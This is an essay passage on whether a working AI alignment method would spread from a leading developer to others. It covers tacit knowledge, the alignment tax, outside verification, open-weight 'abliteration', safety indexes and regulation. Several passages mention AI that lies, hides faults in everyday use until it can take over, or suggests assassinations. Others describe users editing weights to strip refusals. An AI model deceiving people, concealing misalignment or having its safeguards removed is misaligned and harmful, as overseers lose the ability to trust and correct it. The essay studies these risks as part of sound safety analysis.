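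A commenter objected that building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and one misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could do good, because destroying is easier than protecting. The commenter wanted people to inspect every system carefully, and to use any aligned one for alignment research before building another.

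Davidson replied that a single responsible company, "one good apple", might save the rest by sharing a general solution to alignment, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or working out safety practices that make commercial sense. The commenter thought that sharing a solution would be 75% likely to change the risk of catastrophe meaningfully, compared with 30% for the experiments and 20% for the practices, assuming the company actually did these things. But sharing a solution would mean giving valuable intellectual property to competitors, and the commenter had seen companies publish mainly research with no direct use in their products.

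Davidson accepted that companies had commercial reasons not to share, though he thought sharing would fit many companies' missions. He added that the leading company could help without revealing its method. It could use its aligned AI to gather evidence about other companies' systems, or it could prove to the world that its own AI was aligned and gain an economic advantage because no other company could do the same. But that advantage would last only until the others caught up, so it is also a reason to keep the method secret.

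Davidson also expected better odds with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. This depends heavily on whether the projects share the solution. With one project, there is a 40% chance that nobody builds a misaligned system. With five, the three that haven't solved alignment must get the solution from the other two. If each has an independent chance q of getting it, all five are safe with probability q³, and q must be about 74% to match the single project's 40%. Davidson could accept a lower figure because he expects aligned systems to offer some protection against misaligned ones.

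Both became somewhat less hopeful after several companies released models that blatantly lied. The commenter noted that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

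A leader might also keep a method secret out of caution. Some safety methods make AI more capable, and a leader that considers its rivals reckless may not want to strengthen them. The leader therefore has the most reason to withhold methods that improve products, which are the ones rivals would most readily adopt. A leader can easily share a method with no commercial value, but few companies will want it.

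Companies publish some of what they know. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how their models should behave. A later developer can learn from them what behavior the leader wanted, but not which data and settings produced it.

### What written instructions leave out

Even a leader that publishes everything it knows may leave out something important, because it may not realise what made the method work. Sociologists of science use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people have but haven't written down, and perhaps can't.

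In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how physicists copied a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

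Some of the difficulty was deliberate. Competing scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. One told Collins that he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

But the successful laboratories also didn't fully understand their own lasers. One laser worked because of a transformer's inductance, which people then thought quite insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One group found this impossible, but another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

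Nuclear weapons are a much larger example. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if people stopped designing them and trained no successors, building them again would partly mean reinventing them. They summarised the history in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

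Missing know-how explains only part of these delays, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same reliance on skilled people decades later. American weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

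The comparison fits the judgement that goes into training an AI model. Somebody has to choose the mix of data, notice when a run is going wrong, and decide whether an odd result matters. A leader that has succeeded only once may not know which of its choices were responsible. A later developer might then copy a costly step that does nothing, like the precise machining, and miss one that nobody had noticed, like the transformer.

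In other ways AI is easier to copy than the laser. Two companies can have exactly the same code and data, whereas no two laboratories can have identical electrodes. The leader could even hand over its pretrained model. AI agents can also do much of the trial and error cheaply, at least for known faults in small models. And an aligned AI could advise many companies at once. One of the laser's inventors, by contrast, travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and said that requests for talks had stopped his development work for a full year.

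The comparison is also too optimistic because a laboratory knew it had copied the laser when the laser worked. A crude copy may also be good enough for a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly, and even that could destroy a city. A crude copy of an alignment method, however, might leave the system misaligned. Missing know-how could therefore slow the spread of alignment more than the spread of dangerous AI.

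### Would a later developer accept the cost?

A company that has the method and the skill to use it must still decide whether to accept the alignment tax, the performance or income lost by making an AI aligned. Adversarial training, for example, makes a model behave more predictably in unusual situations but can make it perform worse in ordinary ones. An AI that doesn't seek resources or influence may also earn less in the short run than one that does.

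The tax is hardest on companies that are already behind. If Kokotajlo is right that it would delay a company by more than three months, it would at least double the lag of the best open-weight model.

The best measurements of the alignment tax so far come from small models. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found took few resources, but they all made the models worse at following instructions. If larger models behave similarly, the main drawback would be a less useful product. But alignment work on a frontier model is very different, so we can infer little from these figures about the full tax there.

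Some AI safety researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative. They use the term "alignment windfalls" for investments that help with alignment and raise profits within about a year. Their usual example is training on human ratings. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassinations to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, and further training on human ratings made it safer and more valuable. They argue that researchers should look for more such methods, since companies will build more powerful AI anyway.

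Human ratings are a slightly misleading example, because training on them teaches a model both to give helpful answers and to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the commercial value probably comes from the helpful answers, and a company could keep those while dropping many of the refusals. Even a safety method that slightly improves the product has a cost if the company could improve it much more by spending the same money elsewhere.

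A more serious problem is that "alignment tax" can mean either how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of today's models or how much harder it is to build a safe, extremely powerful AI than a dangerous one. The first could be negative even if the second were very high. Results from training on human ratings are good evidence only about the first.

Davidson and the commenter also disagreed about what customers would pay for. The commenter compared alignment to a company's good environmental and social record, which changes buyers' behaviour only a little. Davidson answered that customers would benefit personally from an aligned AI, because a misaligned one might steal from them. But an advanced misaligned system would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers would see few failures. Davidson thought they might still worry if they had seen such systems misbehave in well-planned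 ways in laboratory tests.

Commercial pressure therefore seems most likely to help with failures that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It will probably do little about a hidden fault that matters only when a system has a chance to take over, unless researchers can demonstrate the fault first.

### How could an outsider tell whether the method worked?

A later developer needs to check the leader's claim before adopting the method, and then check its own copy. It may not want to take the leader's word for either, especially if, as Critch fears, it already suspects the leader wants to shut it down.

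The commenter expected the technical argument to be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could verify it. Davidson replied that this is quite common and that everyone else can defer to a regulator or a government institute such as UK AISI. Almost all airline passengers, for example, fly without being able to check the aircraft's safety case.

His answer works if only a few people can check the argument, but not if nobody can, because an institute can't verify something that none of its staff or advisers understands. Aviation regulators also learned a great deal from crashes, and nobody can learn that way from a failed critical try. If most systems were unsafe to begin with, even passing a good test would leave a lot of doubt about whether a system was safe.

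An institute could learn more by testing the method as well as the finished model. It might train several kinds of misalignment into small models and see whether the method removes them. It could also give the written instructions to a team that had never spoken to the leader, to use on a different company's model. If the team failed, that might reveal a missing step before a later developer relied on the instructions. Passing these tests would not prove that the method works on more capable systems, because faults that arise naturally in those systems may be harder to remove than ones researchers put in on purpose.

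People also need to know what an official approval means before they can rely on it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, August 2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI. Secrecy can be justified, because developers may train their models to pass a test if they know its details. But without the framework, a company in China or Europe would have little basis for judging what the American evaluators had established.

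If a false success gets past the checkers, doing the other steps well makes things worse. A leading developer that freely shared a cheap method with excellent instructions would spread the same hidden fault to every company that trusted it.

### Developers and users who do not want the method

Some developers may not want their systems to behave as the leader's do. A company might want an AI that obeys its owner without objection, or think that refusals annoy customers. Help with the method won't change such a company's mind, but evidence that its own system might turn against it could, because a developer that wants obedience has reason to avoid an AI that disobeys when it can get away with it.

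Open-weight models add another difficulty, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Users can also "abliterate" it, which means editing the weights to remove the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer could therefore copy the leader's method perfectly and still not control how the versions people run will behave.

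Removing a model's refusals makes it dangerous in the wrong hands, but doesn't necessarily give it aims of its own, which is the kind of misalignment that matters most here. Further reinforcement learning on tasks where gaining power is rewarded might create such aims. Once an open-weight model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each person who retrains it could be making another critical try, and there may be thousands of them. Developers might have to keep the weights of such models private, unless someone finds safety training that users can't remove or defences good enough to contain the results.

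Governments and companies have so far only acknowledged the problem. In the Paris Call of November 2026, whose text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "acknowledge the risk" from removing safeguards and name abliteration. They also stress the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety. They don't promise to withhold any model's weights or to make safeguards harder to remove.

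### What pushes developers to adopt safety methods?

Public comparison is the mildest form of pressure. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, hopes the grades will embarrass companies into doing better. The index's "existential safety" category covers the dangers most relevant to an alignment success.

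| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

The three leading companies share the most information, which is encouraging if one of them is the first to find a working method. But each grade combines ten indicators, so Anthropic's B+ doesn't mean that it publishes the details of its alignment methods. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn whether the companies with low grades had adopted a method.

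Embarrassment over a low ranking seems to move some developers more than others. Since the previous index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safety measures starting to erode before governments had put anything durable in their place.

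The Paris Call is more formal but still voluntary. Its signatories commit to using a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and setting up a public collection of evaluation material. The shared results and material could help a later developer check its own work. But the collection would hold things like test protocols and benchmarks, and nobody has promised to share the training methods that produce good results.

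Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed, so most of the later developers that would need the leader's help have made no commitment under the call.

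Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Both laws apply even to companies that would rather ignore safety, but they let developers choose their alignment methods.

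The United States may soon go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three proposed laws that would each let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. It would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

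Sharing a method doesn't ensure that other developers will use it. If an institute confirmed that the leader's method worked, a government could require every developer to use it or show that its own method was at least as good. Liability would also help, because a company that skipped the method to save money might later have to pay for the damage. Neither would deter a developer that expected to win everything by building advanced AI first, and no court could award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

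Another difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. That is nearly six times the current lag between the best public models and the best open-weight ones.

### Sharing a method and proving its use

A developer can publish a method without applying it to its own strongest model, and a later developer can announce that it has adopted the method but leave out the expensive parts without saying so. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers relied on public material and a voluntary survey, so they could grade companies' disclosures much better than they could confirm what happened during a training run.

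Outside auditors could learn more if they had access to training records and staff. But under the White House deadline, developers hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants more work may be reluctant to fail a client. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as public use. Testing before internal use matters because a system could cause a catastrophe before its developer released it.

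A technical check might help too. A developer could keep a sealed record of its training data and save the model's state at regular intervals. Inspectors could then choose a few short stretches of training at random, rerun them, and compare the results. They could not require an exact match, since even identical runs drift apart, but over a short stretch the difference should be small. Inspectors would also have to account for all of the developer's large computers, because otherwise it could train one model by the approved method for them to examine and use another for its real work.
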